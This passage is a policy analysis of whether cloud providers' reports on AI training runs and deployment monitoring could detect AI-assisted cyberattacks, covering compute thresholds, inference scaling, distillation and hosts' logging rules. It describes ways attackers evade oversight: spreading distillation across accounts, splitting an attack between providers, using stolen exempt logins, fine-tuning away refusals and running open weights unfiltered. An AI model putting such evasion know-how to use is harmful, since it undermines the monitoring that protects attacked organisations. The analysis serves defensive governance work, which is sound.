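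Access to the customer's code and data would tell the provider more, but customers would object strongly, and some cloud services use encryption and special hardware to make such access impossible. The same hardware might one day let a customer prove a single fact, such as which data it had used or how the model had performed on a test, without revealing anything else. Heim and colleagues reported that these techniques had not yet been proven in commercial use. Even if they worked, proof that a model had learned from examples of software vulnerabilities would not distinguish the security firm from the laboratory.

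The provider can still examine the customer's identity. Egan and Heim listed warning signs such as an unclear source of funds, directors with ties to a country of concern, and a request for far more computing than the leading models need. Most of these are facts about the customer, which a government laboratory renting through a front company would try to hide.

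## The argument that training runs give early warning

A cloud provider's report on a training run would reveal little about the customer's purpose, but it would come early. A government that hears of a powerful model while the weights are still on rented machines can question the customer, warn defenders or try to stop the work. This early warning is the best reason for monitoring training. Supporters developed the argument mostly with the general dangers of AI in mind, so we need to examine whether it holds for cyberattacks in particular.

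The argument is that a model good enough to change what attackers can do needs a very large training run. Few organisations can afford one, and those that rent the machines can hardly hide the run from their cloud provider. The size of the run gives a rough idea of what the model will be able to do. Training takes weeks, so officials have time to respond, and they should do so then because nobody can recall weights that have spread. Stopping one model in the data centre could prevent every attack that its copies would have assisted.

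The point about recall is hard to dispute, because weights are a file and anyone who has a copy can easily make more. This shows that early intervention would be valuable, but whether a training report makes it possible depends on the other claims.

### How many large runs there are

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes computing power as a good input for governments to target when regulating AI, particularly the models that need the most of it. It also warns that this approach becomes less effective over time, since an ability that first needs a very large training run may need a much smaller one a few years later.

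Large runs are also becoming more common. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projects that 165 models will have passed the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵ operations by the end of 2028, that 81 will have passed 10²⁶, and that the number added will grow each year. The paper warns that this could strain regulators. Still, a large cloud provider has far more than 165 customers, and a competently staffed agency could look at each model.

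However, providers would see more large jobs than finished models. *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, cites press reports that most of OpenAI's computing in 2024 went into experiments rather than inference or the training of finished models. A provider would have to distinguish such experiments from the run that produces a finished model.

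Commerce could reduce the number of reports by raising the compute threshold. Feldgoise and Dohmen recommended that it set such a threshold and adjust it regularly, a method they called imperfect but probably the best available. With a low threshold, officials would receive more reports than they could review, and with a high one they would miss smaller models with worrying capabilities.

A threshold that rises with the leading models can help officials look out for new abilities, but it will exclude more and more models whose abilities already threaten cyber-security. A model that can break into a company's network can still do so after larger models are built.

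### Size as a guide to hacking ability

CSET read the proposal's list of capabilities as covering nearly any model that can write code, so the list would not have helped officials choose which large models to worry about. They would have had to rely heavily on size.

Feldgoise and Dohmen also pointed out that capability can change during development. A developer might train a model several times, passing the threshold each time, and find worrying capabilities only in the last version. Many capabilities become clear only after extensive red-team testing, and some only after the model has been deployed and caused harm.

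The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) later saw an example of this when testing models on two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. One represents a corporate network and takes 32 steps to complete, and the other represents an industrial control system. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports results for two versions of Anthropic's Mythos Preview. The newer version completed the corporate range in six of ten attempts and the industrial range, which no model had completed before, in three of ten. AISI concluded that a notable jump in capability does not always require a new model. A report on the original training run would have given an official no reason to expect the jump.

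The researcher Sara Hooker made a broader criticism of compute thresholds in 2024. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes her view that the relationship between compute and risk is "highly uncertain and rapidly changing", so thresholds fixed in law are "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of ways to govern AI models in use, summarises two of her reasons: more training does not reliably mean more risk, and a threshold ignores abilities that emerge from how people use a model.

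Defenders of thresholds concede much of this. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), by Heim and Koessler, presents them as a first filter, useful because compute is easy to measure and correlates with capability. Regulators would then examine the selected models more closely, for instance by testing them. Heim and Koessler think it misguided to ask whether compute or capability thresholds are better, because each supplements the other. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025), by Pistillo and Villalobos, calls thresholds "simple and clean, albeit imprecise". Ansari, too, would keep them only as a preliminary screen.

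This is a reasonable defence of thresholds, but it gives little support to the cloud proposal. A first filter is useful if further checks follow it, and the proposal included no tests of the models that providers reported. Officials would have had only the filter's result and a right to ask questions.

Test results give some support for using model size as a filter. *DefenderBench* (2025), a set of cyber-security tasks for AI models, found that larger models generally did better. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 81.65 overall, and the best open-weight model, Llama 3.3 with 70 billion weights, scored 71.81. A one-billion-weight version of Llama succeeded only 8.33 per cent of the time in a simulated network attack. But size was not the only factor, since the 70-billion-weight Llama also beat GPT-3.5, a much older OpenAI model that scored 52.99.

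The number of weights is also only one part of the size of a training run. A common rule of thumb is:

training operations ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of tokens

A token is a unit of text, typically a short word or part of a longer one. For each token, the forward pass takes about two operations per weight and the backward pass about four. Two models with the same number of weights can therefore need very different amounts of computing, depending on how much text they are trained on.

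OpenAI's GPT-5 is an exception to the rule that more training makes a better model. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that GPT-5 very likely needed less computing than its predecessor, although it did better on many useful tasks, including coding. OpenAI had concentrated on post-training, the further training that follows a model's main training on large amounts of text. Epoch AI roughly estimates that new methods for teaching models to reason let a developer cut the main training about tenfold without losing performance. In its example, a developer that had spent $200 million on main training and $2 million on post-training could get the same result by spending $20 million on main training and the same amount as before on post-training.

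A tenfold saving reduces a run of 10²⁶ operations to about 10²⁵. Epoch AI expected the exception to be temporary, because developers would soon use up the gains that need little compute and return to larger runs. That would restore some of the link between size and capability among the newest models, but it would not help officials recognise a smaller model whose developer had used the same methods.

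A customer can also add hacking skill to a finished model with little computing. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, fine-tuning typically takes less than 1 per cent of the computing used for the original training. In *Cyber-Zero* (2025), researchers fine-tuned two small open-weight models, with 8 and 14 billion weights, on security tasks. Across three sets of tests, the fine-tuned models did better than the originals at every number of attempts allowed per task, from one to five. The experiment shows that an attacker can improve a model's hacking ability without approaching any legal threshold. It does not show that fine-tuning can match a very large run, because the models were small and were compared only with their own earlier versions.

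### Computing spent after training

The same weights can produce very different results depending on how long the model works on a problem. A model that attacks a test system may try one approach, read the error message, correct its program and try again. Each step uses more tokens and therefore more computing power for inference.

AISI and the security company Irregular measured the effect by letting models work for much longer than usual. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes tests in which each attempt could use up to 50 million tokens. About 8 per cent of the tasks yielded only after the limit rose from 10 to 50 million. Success grew roughly with the logarithm of the tokens used:

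success rate ≈ a + b × log₂(tokens)

Here *a* and *b* are constants that depend on the model and the tasks. Each doubling of the tokens adds about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. AISI illustrates this with a model that succeeds 5 per cent of the time with 2 million tokens and 30 per cent with 50 million. That is a gain of 25 points for 25 times as many tokens, or about 5.4 points per doubling. If the pattern continued, another 25 points would take 1.25 billion tokens.

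The extra computing is cheap compared with training. An attempt at the 50-million-token limit cost about $10 on average and never more than $60, whereas Egan and Heim estimate that a training run at their proposed threshold would cost $50 million.

Later results show how much a single figure for a model's ability can mislead. AISI estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task it can complete with 80 per cent reliability, measured by how long a skilled person would need. In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, raising the token limit from 2.5 million to 50 million lifted the leading models' horizon on cyber tasks from about 2 hours to about 14. The 14-hour figure is less certain, because the longest task AISI listed for its set would take a person 12 hours. But the horizon clearly rose with the limit, and no model completed the corporate cyber range with fewer than 30 million tokens.

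Hacking seems to benefit more from extra inference compute than many other activities do. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) compared tests in several fields. On 71 short hacking exercises, all ten models were still improving at the 50-million-token limit, but on a set of medical questions every model levelled off early. AISI suggests that extra compute helps most where a model can check its own work, for example by running an exploit to see whether it succeeds.

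This complicates using training size as a measure of cyber capability. In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord argues that extra inference might make a model below a training threshold as powerful as one above it. Ansari gives a hypothetical example in which a capability that would otherwise need 10²⁶ training operations needs only 10²⁴, because extra computation during use makes up the difference. He also notes that the thresholds in the AI Act and Order 14110 do not mention inference.

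Yet extra inference cannot fully replace training. Ord himself notes that models plateau, and that a GPT-4-level model might be unable to use most of a 100,000-fold increase in inference. McFadyen and colleagues found such a plateau on the corporate cyber range, where the oldest of the five models they compared stopped improving before reaching the token limit.

*Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, another AISI study, allows a rough comparison of the two effects. With a limit of 10 million tokens, OpenAI's GPT-4o, from August 2024, completed an average of 1.7 of the corporate range's 32 steps. Anthropic's Opus 4.6, from February 2026, completed 9.8, nearly six times as many. Raising the limit tenfold, to 100 million tokens, improved a model's results by at most 59 per cent. On this test, eighteen months of model development improved results much more than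 a tenfold increase in inference.

That comparison supports monitoring how developers make models, but not necessarily monitoring the size of their training runs. Between 2024 and 2026 developers changed their methods and data as well as the amount of computing they used, and the study does not separate the effects of these changes. A training report would have included the amount of computing and some information on training practices. An official could have guessed from this that a strong model was coming, but would not have known whether it could complete two steps of an attack or twenty.

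Ord considers counting inference toward the thresholds as well, but sees a serious problem. The thresholds would then depend on how each customer used the model, so a regulator could not apply them by looking at training alone.

### Distillation

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. A developer sends the stronger model, or "teacher", many questions and tasks, keeps the best answers, and trains its own "student" model on them. The student acquires some of the teacher's skills without repeating the training that produced them.

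In September 2026 the US National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued an advisory on distillation by Chinese companies. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* reports that the agencies named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, and accused them of extracting capabilities from American models through millions of exchanges since at least late 2024. The agencies called distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' development strategy. Moonshot alone had allegedly used 18 American models. AFCEA's *CISA Warns AI Companies of Malicious Knowledge Distillation Campaigns* reports that, according to the agencies, the practice gave the companies new capabilities in less time and at lower cost.

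A distillation run can be small. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite* (2026), a Reuters report based on more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, describes a published 2024 project at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. The researchers selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with another OpenAI model, and assembled 10,750 examples in two languages. They used these to further train an Alibaba model with 72 billion weights.

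Suppose, generously, that each example contained 10,000 tokens. By the rule of thumb above, one pass through the data would take:

6 × 72 billion weights × 107.5 million tokens ≈ 5 × 10¹⁹ operations

That is about 200,000 times smaller than the European threshold and two million times smaller than the American one. OpenAI had already trained the teacher, and Alibaba had already paid for the student's original training. With a threshold at 10²⁶, a provider would have reported no jobs of this size, but it might have had to report thousands if Commerce had applied its definition of training without a threshold.

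A US official told Reuters that the US government considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. But two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations said it was only one factor, alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. According to AsiaOne, distillation cannot reproduce all of a leading model's capabilities or remove the need for advanced computing.

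The US official has an interest in blaming the practice, and people close to the Chinese companies have an interest in playing it down. Whichever side is right, judging a Chinese model by the size of its training run would tend to underestimate it, because better algorithms and data also let a developer get more capability from the same number of operations.

Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, head of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, argues that the abilities of distilled models may not last as methods of detecting and blocking distillation improve. Those methods depend on watching how customers use hosted models. According to the September advisory, the developers of student models have responded by spreading their requests across many accounts, cloud providers and resellers. The company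 that runs the teacher therefore has the best chance of noticing distillation, because the student's training run may look too small to matter.

### What an official could do with a report

Suppose an official at the Commerce Department receives a report on a foreign software company. The company has rented 100,000 AI chips for a training run that will take about 10²⁶ operations and finish in three weeks. It has given an address, paid by bank transfer, and said it is making a coding assistant.

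The official could compare the name with intelligence files and sanctions lists, and ask the provider for more information. If the company turned out to be a front for a foreign military, other agencies could investigate it and perhaps persuade the provider to end the contract. The report would then have been useful, but the decisive fact would be the customer's identity, which the provider should already have checked when it opened the account. The official would mainly use the size of the run to decide which of many foreign customers to examine first.

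If the company's identity raised no suspicion, the official would have to decide what to do about the model itself. CSET, in its January 2024 comment on chip export rules, suggested starting with notifications alone, so that Commerce could adjust the threshold and work out practical problems with the providers. Later the department might require developers to test their models to a common standard, which did not yet exist. CSET also described a simpler approach, in which Commerce would treat all large models alike and decide according to the customer. A model from a company based in China might then cause more concern than one from a company based in Britain. Officials would not have to judge capabilities, but they would treat many harmless companies as suspects.

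The official could also warn defenders, but the warning would be vague. A hospital or power company needs to know which systems to repair, or at least which kinds of attack are becoming easier. It could learn neither from the number of operations in a training run. AISI and others get far more informative results by testing finished models, and those results can still arrive early enough to be useful. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* finds that recent open-weight models match the cyber capabilities of hosted models from four to seven months earlier. Testing a new hosted model could therefore give defenders several months' notice before anyone can download a similar one. A report at the start of training would extend that notice by the weeks of training and any delay before release, but it would contain much less information.

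Defenders have also had plenty of general warning. AISI estimated in February 2026 that the length of cyber tasks models could complete had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, and two later models exceeded that trend. In June 2026 the cyber-security agencies of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) urged organisations to prepare for faster and more sophisticated attacks. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, took this to mean that the agencies no longer believed they could keep powerful hacking capabilities from malicious users. If he is right, the advice to defenders is the same whether or not another foreign company is training a large model.

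Training reports could still be useful as intelligence. CSET thought that information about Chinese customers' use of advanced chips could help American officials measure China's progress in AI and make better policy. That is a sensible reason to collect figures on computing, but it is very different from preventing a particular attack, and Commerce did not give it as a reason for the rule.

### The state laboratory

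The case for training reports is strongest when a laboratory wants to train a model more capable than any it can download or use through a company's servers. Nobody outside the laboratory could test such a model before the laboratory used it, so defenders would get no warning from AISI or the developer. A cloud provider's report might be the only sign that the model existed.

A government laboratory has good reasons not to rent American machines, though. CSET thought Chinese organisations doing national security work were unlikely to use American or other foreign cloud services, because doing so would expose sensitive data to foreign intelligence. Chinese law on data transfers would also prevent most military and intelligence organisations from sending such data abroad. Laboratories with better security are less likely to appear in a cloud provider's reports.

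A shortage of chips could change this. CSET expected Chinese customers in general to become more interested in foreign data centres if the chips available at home fell further behind. The gap is now large. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimates that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 7 per cent of the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. But a laboratory does not need the largest data centre to train a model, and a government can give its own military priority over commercial customers.

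The laboratory could also save computing by training its model on the outputs of American models. AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026), based on a Reuters review of more than 80 academic papers and patents, reports that Chinese military researchers have used outputs from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models to train domestic systems. This method requires no large American training run, though the report concerns defence in general and does not establish that the researchers built a hacking model.

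Of the three attackers in the test cases, training reports could directly expose only the state laboratory, and only if it needed a large new model, rented American machines and failed to hide its identity. Nobody has reliable figures for how many attackers fit that description. They probably account for a very small share of attacks, because a training run of this size costs tens of millions of dollars and most criminals can make do with an existing model. Their share of the possible damage could be much larger, because a government with a model ahead of everyone else's could attack well-defended targets that ordinary criminals cannot reach.

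## What can be seen of a deployment

The criminal group and the intruder use models that other people trained, so monitoring can detect them only while they deploy one. Feldgoise and Dohmen suggested that Commerce identify deployments of dual-use models on cloud platforms "if it's technologically feasible". Whether it is feasible depends on who runs the model. A company that runs a model for its users can read every request. A cloud provider that only rents out the servers can see that a customer is using its chips, but normally cannot see what the customer asks the model to do.

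### Four deployment arrangements

People deploy models in four main ways:

- The developer offers a hosted model, which it runs itself. Large cloud companies also sell access to some of these models under agreements with their developers.
- Another company downloads an open-weight model, runs it, and sells access in the same way.
- The user downloads an open-weight model and runs it on servers rented from a cloud provider.
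- The user runs a model on their own machines, having either downloaded or trained it.

The table shows what people other than the user can see in each arrangement, and who can refuse service.

| Arrangement | Requests | Account | Amount of computing | Network traffic | Who can refuse service |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted model | Host | Host | Host, for each request | Host, for traffic between itself and the user | Host |
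| Open-weight model served by another company | Serving company | Serving company, or a reseller | Serving company, for each request | Serving company, for traffic between itself and the user | Serving company, though the user can go to another |
| Open-weight model on rented servers | Nobody | Cloud provider | Cloud provider, in chip-hours | Cloud provider, mainly addresses and volumes | Cloud provider |
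| User's own machines | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody | Internet provider, mainly addresses and volumes | Internet provider, by cutting the connection |

The traffic between an attacker and a victim may take a different route from the requests to the model. A model that helps in an attack proposes commands, and software on some machine runs them. Ansari found that OpenAI offers customers an isolated environment on its own systems for running commands, while customers of Anthropic's tool for operating a computer must supply the machine themselves. When the customer supplies the machine, Anthropic can read the commands and the results returned to the model, but the connections to the victim do not pass through its network.

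### Hosted models

A hosted model easily meets CSET's condition, because the host chose which model to run and knows which accounts use it. Finding the attackers among those users is harder, and how well a host can do it depends partly on which requests it checks and how long it keeps them.

Hosts generally start with automated checks. Google Cloud runs classifiers over its customers' use of AI models and may store suspicious prompts for up to 90 days, during which authorised employees can assess them. Microsoft uses software and staff to look for harmful content and patterns of abuse. OpenAI keeps its abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default, according to the company documents Ansari collected in May 2026.

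Some hosts apply stricter rules to the most capable models. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, runs Bedrock, a service for using other developers' models. In April 2026, according to its *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, AWS stored no prompts or outputs on Bedrock, and no person reviewed them. By November, the European edition of the documentation listed exceptions. AWS now keeps all traffic to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 for up to 30 days, and its staff may review whatever the classifiers flag. For OpenAI's hosted models, it keeps only the flagged traffic, also for up to 30 days.

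Google likewise logs every prompt and response for Claude Mythos and Claude Fable, and keeps the logs for up to 30 days. Google Cloud's customer contract, the *Advanced AI Safety Addendum*, allows up to 60 days. To use Fable 5 or Mythos 5 through Google, customers must also let it share the data with Anthropic. AWS does not give developers the traffic it stores, so an intruder who split an attack between AWS and Anthropic's own service could leave each company with only part of the evidence.

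Many business customers can avoid having their prompts stored. By default, Google exempts customers with a negotiated master agreement from its ordinary logging, and others can apply for an exemption. OpenAI approves some customers for zero data retention, and AWS lets eligible customers request it for OpenAI's models. AWS has also exempted companies in one of its programmes from the Fable rule until the end of 2026. A new customer planning a crime would probably struggle to get such an exemption. But Google's exemption applies to the account, so an intruder who bought stolen login details for an exempt company could use the model without Google storing any prompts.

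The storage periods are also short for an investigation. Commerce wanted cloud providers to keep identity records for two years after an account closed, whereas these hosts keep prompts for one to three months. If a victim discovers a break-in after four months, the host may still know who held the account but will probably have deleted the requests. The account's owner may have no copy either, because Bedrock's request log for customers is off by default, as the security company Trend Micro points out.

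When AWS detects a possible violation, it may email the account's contact address to ask for an explanation, and it may suspend a customer who doesn't reply or comply. Google may also have an employee contact the customer before suspension. Contacting the customer first gives a genuine security firm a chance to show that its client agreed to the test, but it also gives an intruder time to finish the attack.

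Filters can block a request immediately, but they vary between companies. Anthropic can stop a response while the model is still generating it. Google's adjustable filters cover hate speech, harassment, sexually explicit material and dangerous content, but have no separate category for hacking.

Hosts can also check customers before giving them access. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register before using the models most capable of exploiting security flaws. The host could learn from registration whether a customer is a real security firm, which the requests alone may not show. But Microsoft requires no registration form for most of the models it sells on its Azure cloud. It requires one only for models it designates as limited access and for customers who want to change the filters or the abuse monitoring.

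Limits on volume do little to stop a single attack. In Ansari's documents, Anthropic allows 30,000 input tokens a minute on its lowest paid tier and up to 10 million on a higher one. AISI has allowed models up to 100 million tokens for each attempt on its corporate cyber range. If all of those were input tokens, an account on the lowest tier could send them in about 56 hours, and one with the 10-million limit in ten minutes.

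### Open-weight models served by other companies

When a developer publishes a model's weights, other companies can start selling access to it almost at once. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, released the weights of its Kimi K3 model on 27 July 2026. That day the programmer Willison (2026) found seven companies offering it through OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes users' requests to many hosts. Nvidia also runs the model as a trial service.

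These companies could monitor their customers as closely as OpenAI does, since the requests arrive on machines they control. CSET's proviso therefore holds here too, as long as the serving company is willing to monitor them. Users are harder to identify when they come through a marketplace, because the company running the model may see only the marketplace's account.

The large cloud providers seem to monitor open-weight models less closely than the strongest hosted ones. AWS exempts four open-weight OpenAI models, two gpt-oss and two GPT OSS Safeguard, from its rule on retaining flagged traffic, and lists no storage rule for other developers' open-weight models. Microsoft's *Data, privacy, and security for use of models through the model catalog* describes real-time screening of prompts and outputs, but only if content filtering is enabled. The models themselves store no prompts. Microsoft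 may give a model's publisher the customer's contact details and volume of use, but not the requests, so the publisher could notice unusually heavy use but not learn what the customer was doing.

A serving company may need its own filter, because the safeguards trained into the model may not stop an attacker. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3 together and found that its safeguards did not prevent it from attempting to write exploits or carry out attacks (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). CAISI reached a similar conclusion about GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from another Chinese company. A separate filter can be effective even when the model refuses nothing. Ansari gives the example of Google, which checks requests to Anthropic's models for images of child sexual abuse, in addition to Anthropic's own filtering.

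A customer banned by one of the seven hosts can try the other six, so a refusal by one company achieves less than it would if the model had only one host. Moonshot has some influence over the largest hosts because its licence requires a hosting business whose group revenue exceeds $20 million over twelve months to sign a separate agreement before using the model commercially. Moonshot could in principle use those agreements to demand logging, but it has no such agreement with a small host or with a criminal who downloads the weights.

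A host could not identify an attacker from the size of the bill either. Most of the seven hosts charged $3 per million input tokens, so 100 million would cost $300, plus output charges. AISI estimates that a 100-million-token attempt on its range costs about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, a less capable open-weight model. An ordinary software company could easily spend more than any of these amounts in a day.

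### Open-weight models on rented servers

The criminal group rents servers and installs a downloaded model on them. The cloud provider knows which account rented the servers, which chips they use and how many hours they run. Whether it could detect the attack from this information depends on how much computing an attack needs.

Running a model requires only the forward pass, or about two operations per weight for each token. Many recent models are divided into parts, called experts, and use only some of them for any given token, so the calculation counts only the active weights:

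inference operations ≈ 2 × active weights × tokens

According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, the model has 2.8 trillion weights, of which 104 billion are active at a time. AISI and CAISI tested it on the corporate range, which has about 20 machines and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. With a limit of 100 million tokens, Kimi K3 completed all 32 steps in one of ten attempts and reached step 17 on average. One attempt that used the whole allowance would take:

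2 × 104 billion × 100 million ≈ 2.1 × 10¹⁹ operations

That is about 4.8 million times less than the American threshold of 10²⁶ operations for a training run. A chip sustaining 10¹⁴ operations per second, a tenth of the H100's rated speed, would perform the smaller number of operations in about 58 hours.

The figure is approximate. The formula leaves out some of the work needed to relate each token to the text before it, which grows as the text gets longer. It also counts every token as new, although software can save earlier results and avoid much of the work when a model processes the same text again. But even if the attack took a hundred times as much computing as estimated, the training run would still have used about 48,000 times as much as the attack.

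The range was also easier than many real targets because it had no active defenders and the model started with access to the network. AISI and CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended systems on its own once someone had given it access. Against a stronger target, the model might need many more attempts, or might fail however many it made.

In practice, memory would determine how many chips the group had to rent. Kimi K3's weights take up 1.56 terabytes, according to Willison, and an H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory. The group would need at least 20 chips to hold the weights, or 24 if it rented standard machines with eight chips each. If it kept all 24 for three days, it would be billed for 1,728 chip-hours, compared with about 69 million for the month-long training run described earlier.

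The provider might calculate an upper limit by assuming that the chips ran at full speed throughout, as it would for a training run. The table compares this limit with the attack and with the threshold.

| Use of computing | Operations | How far below the American threshold |
|---|---|---|
| One full attempt on the range | 2.1 × 10¹⁹ | 4.8 million times |
| Ten full attempts | 2.1 × 10²⁰ | 480,000 times |
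| Upper limit for 24 H100s over three days | 6.2 × 10²¹ | 16,000 times |
| Training run at the threshold | 10²⁶ | – |

A provider monitoring only the volume of computing would miss this attack, even if the group repeated it against a thousand companies. The group would need to make nearly five million full attempts to use as much computing as one training run at the threshold.

*Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure as a Service*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, recommended identifying customers above a compute threshold in order to monitor the development of leading models and "large-scale deployment". Such a scheme would detect a company running a chatbot for millions of people, but not a criminal group attacking one business at a time. A much lower threshold would not help, because many harmless customers also rent a few dozen chips for a few days.

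The provider has information besides volumes. It could use a telemetry classifier of the kind already described to infer that the chips were probably running a model and not training one. It could roughly estimate the model's size from the amount of memory in use. It could also notice more than a terabyte arriving from a public site that distributes weights, although a customer could copy the weights from somewhere else.

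A provider could use these signs to identify some deployments of large models, which partly satisfies CSET's proviso. But under a definition as broad as the one Commerce proposed, the provider would only be listing customers who use language models. The list would include both the security firm and the criminals, each running the same model on 24 chips.

Traffic to the victim is a better sign of an attack. If the rented servers scan thousands of addresses or repeatedly try to log in to another company's network, the provider can notice this whether or not AI is involved. The group could hide this traffic from the provider whose chips run the model by sending the attack through ordinary servers rented from another provider. The first provider would see a customer running a model, the second would see suspicious connections, and neither could connect the two without the other's records.

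Microsoft's rules for its own cloud reflect this loss of control. When Microsoft serves a model through its interface, it can screen the requests. When customers install the weights on dedicated virtual machines, they manage the machines themselves. Customers who download the weights to use elsewhere are solely responsible for what happens to the data.

### The user's own machines

When a model runs on the user's own machines, no company can see the requests sent to it or measure the computing it uses. The internet provider can see which addresses the machines connect to, and the victim can see the connections that reach its network. Neither can normally tell whether a model or a person chose the commands.

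CSET's suggestion covered only cloud platforms, so it did not apply to this arrangement. AISI points out that monitoring, classifiers and bans all require control over access to the model, so nobody can apply them everywhere once the weights are public.

The cost of hardware limits who can work this way. A small criminal group is unlikely to own 24 data-centre chips, though it could choose a smaller model that needs fewer. The state laboratory faces no such obstacle once it has copied its weights home, because running the model can take far fewer machines than training it did.

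### How ready the tools are

*Beyond Training* (Ansari, September 2026) lists twenty tools for governing models in use and assesses how ready each one is. Six monitor what a model is doing, for example by counting the tokens in each request or linking requests to an account. Seven verify that such information is true, and seven enforce limits, for example by filtering outputs, capping the rate of use or suspending a customer.

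He rates each tool on a four-point scale:

- *Currently deployable* means that at least one major provider already uses the underlying technology in a commercial product. Fifteen of the twenty tools have this rating.
- *Near-term* means that the technology exists but needs two or three years of further work. This applies to two tools. One classifies requests by which experts inside the model they activate, and the other uses secure hardware to prove which model produced an answer.
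- *Requires R&D* means that important parts are missing and may take five to ten years. Ansari gives this rating to mathematical proofs that a particular model produced an output, and to hardware certificates attached to each output.
- *Speculative* means that no working product exists. The only example is measuring the energy used by each request as a means of oversight.

The top rating shows that a company sells the technology, but not that the technology would catch an attacker. One of the fifteen tools reports the results of capability tests, and Ansari acknowledges that outsiders must take the developer's word for them. Another shows the model's written reasoning, which may not reflect how the model reached its answer.

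The ratings are mostly Ansari's own judgement. A second rater scored a random sample of seven tools without seeing Ansari's ratings. The second rater agreed exactly on five and rated the other two, visible reasoning and signed records of a model's actions, one step more cautiously. If the second rater is right about both, thirteen tools are currently deployable, not fifteen.

Ansari reports a weighted kappa of 0.74 between the two raters. Kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce, with 1 meaning perfect agreement, and the weighted version gives partial credit for ratings that nearly match. Without that credit, kappa falls to 0.53. The sample is so small that changing one rating would move the weighted kappa by about 0.13.

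The evidence also has gaps. Ansari searched the documents of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and AWS for keywords instead of reading them in full. He left out Microsoft's service because it largely resells OpenAI's models, and he did not rate deployment on users' own machines separately. His review dates from May 2026, before AWS published its rule on keeping Fable traffic.

Ansari then assesses how well each tool would work against different adversaries at three levels of ability. The table shows how many of the twenty tools he considers adequate against two kinds of adversary, those who use a model through a host and those who operate the model.

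| Adversary | Low ability | Medium ability | High ability, such as a state |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | 13 | 6 | 3 |
| Operator | 9 | 2 | 0 |

The second rater did not check these judgements, so small differences between them mean little. The general pattern is plausible because a host can filter, slow down or suspend its own users, whereas an operator can switch the controls off.

The nine tools that Ansari considers adequate against an unskilled operator would do little against the criminal group. Seven of them enforce limits, and his evidence for those comes from commercial platforms that apply the limits to their own customers. The group has no such platform between it and the model, and it needs no skill at evading a filter if it can run Kimi K3 without one. Ansari acknowledges that tools that depend on a platform lose their effectiveness when people run open-weight models themselves.

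Someone with a model's weights can also get around the controls by fine-tuning the model to stop refusing harmful requests. A host can still put a separate filter around the altered model or suspend the account, but only if the model runs on its machines.

Against a capable state that operates the model itself, Ansari considers seventeen tools inadequate and three partly effective: proof from secure hardware, signed records of the model's actions, and limits on the rate of use. Even these three would do little against the state laboratory. Signed records and hardware proofs are useful when someone else insists on checking them, and nobody checks a laboratory running its own model at home. Ansari considers rate limits partly effective because an operator still needs a commercial platform to reach commercial scale. The laboratory doesn't need that scale, because it has no customers to serve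 and, at 2.1 × 10¹⁹ operations per attempt, could attack many targets with a few dozen chips of its own. Against such adversaries, Ansari would rely on chip controls and export restrictions.

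## The argument that harm depends on use

In the first half of CSET's argument, Feldgoise and Dohmen reasoned that harm depends largely on how a model is used, which nobody knows until it is deployed. One test of this is the cases published by companies that host AI models, which have caught attackers by monitoring their use of the models.

The argument that harm depends on use is sound as worded. The security firm and the criminal group in the test cases run the same model, and only the criminals do damage. But harm also depends on the model's capability, since a criminal whose model gets stuck after two steps of an attack can do less damage than one whose model can finish it. Harm requires both a capable model and someone who misuses it, so a government could in principle intervene at either point.

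CSET's suggestion that Commerce look for deployments also depends on someone being able to observe the use, which is not always possible.

### An espionage campaign run through Claude

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic discovered that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state was using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to break into organisations. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports about 30 targets, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that a handful of the intrusions succeeded.

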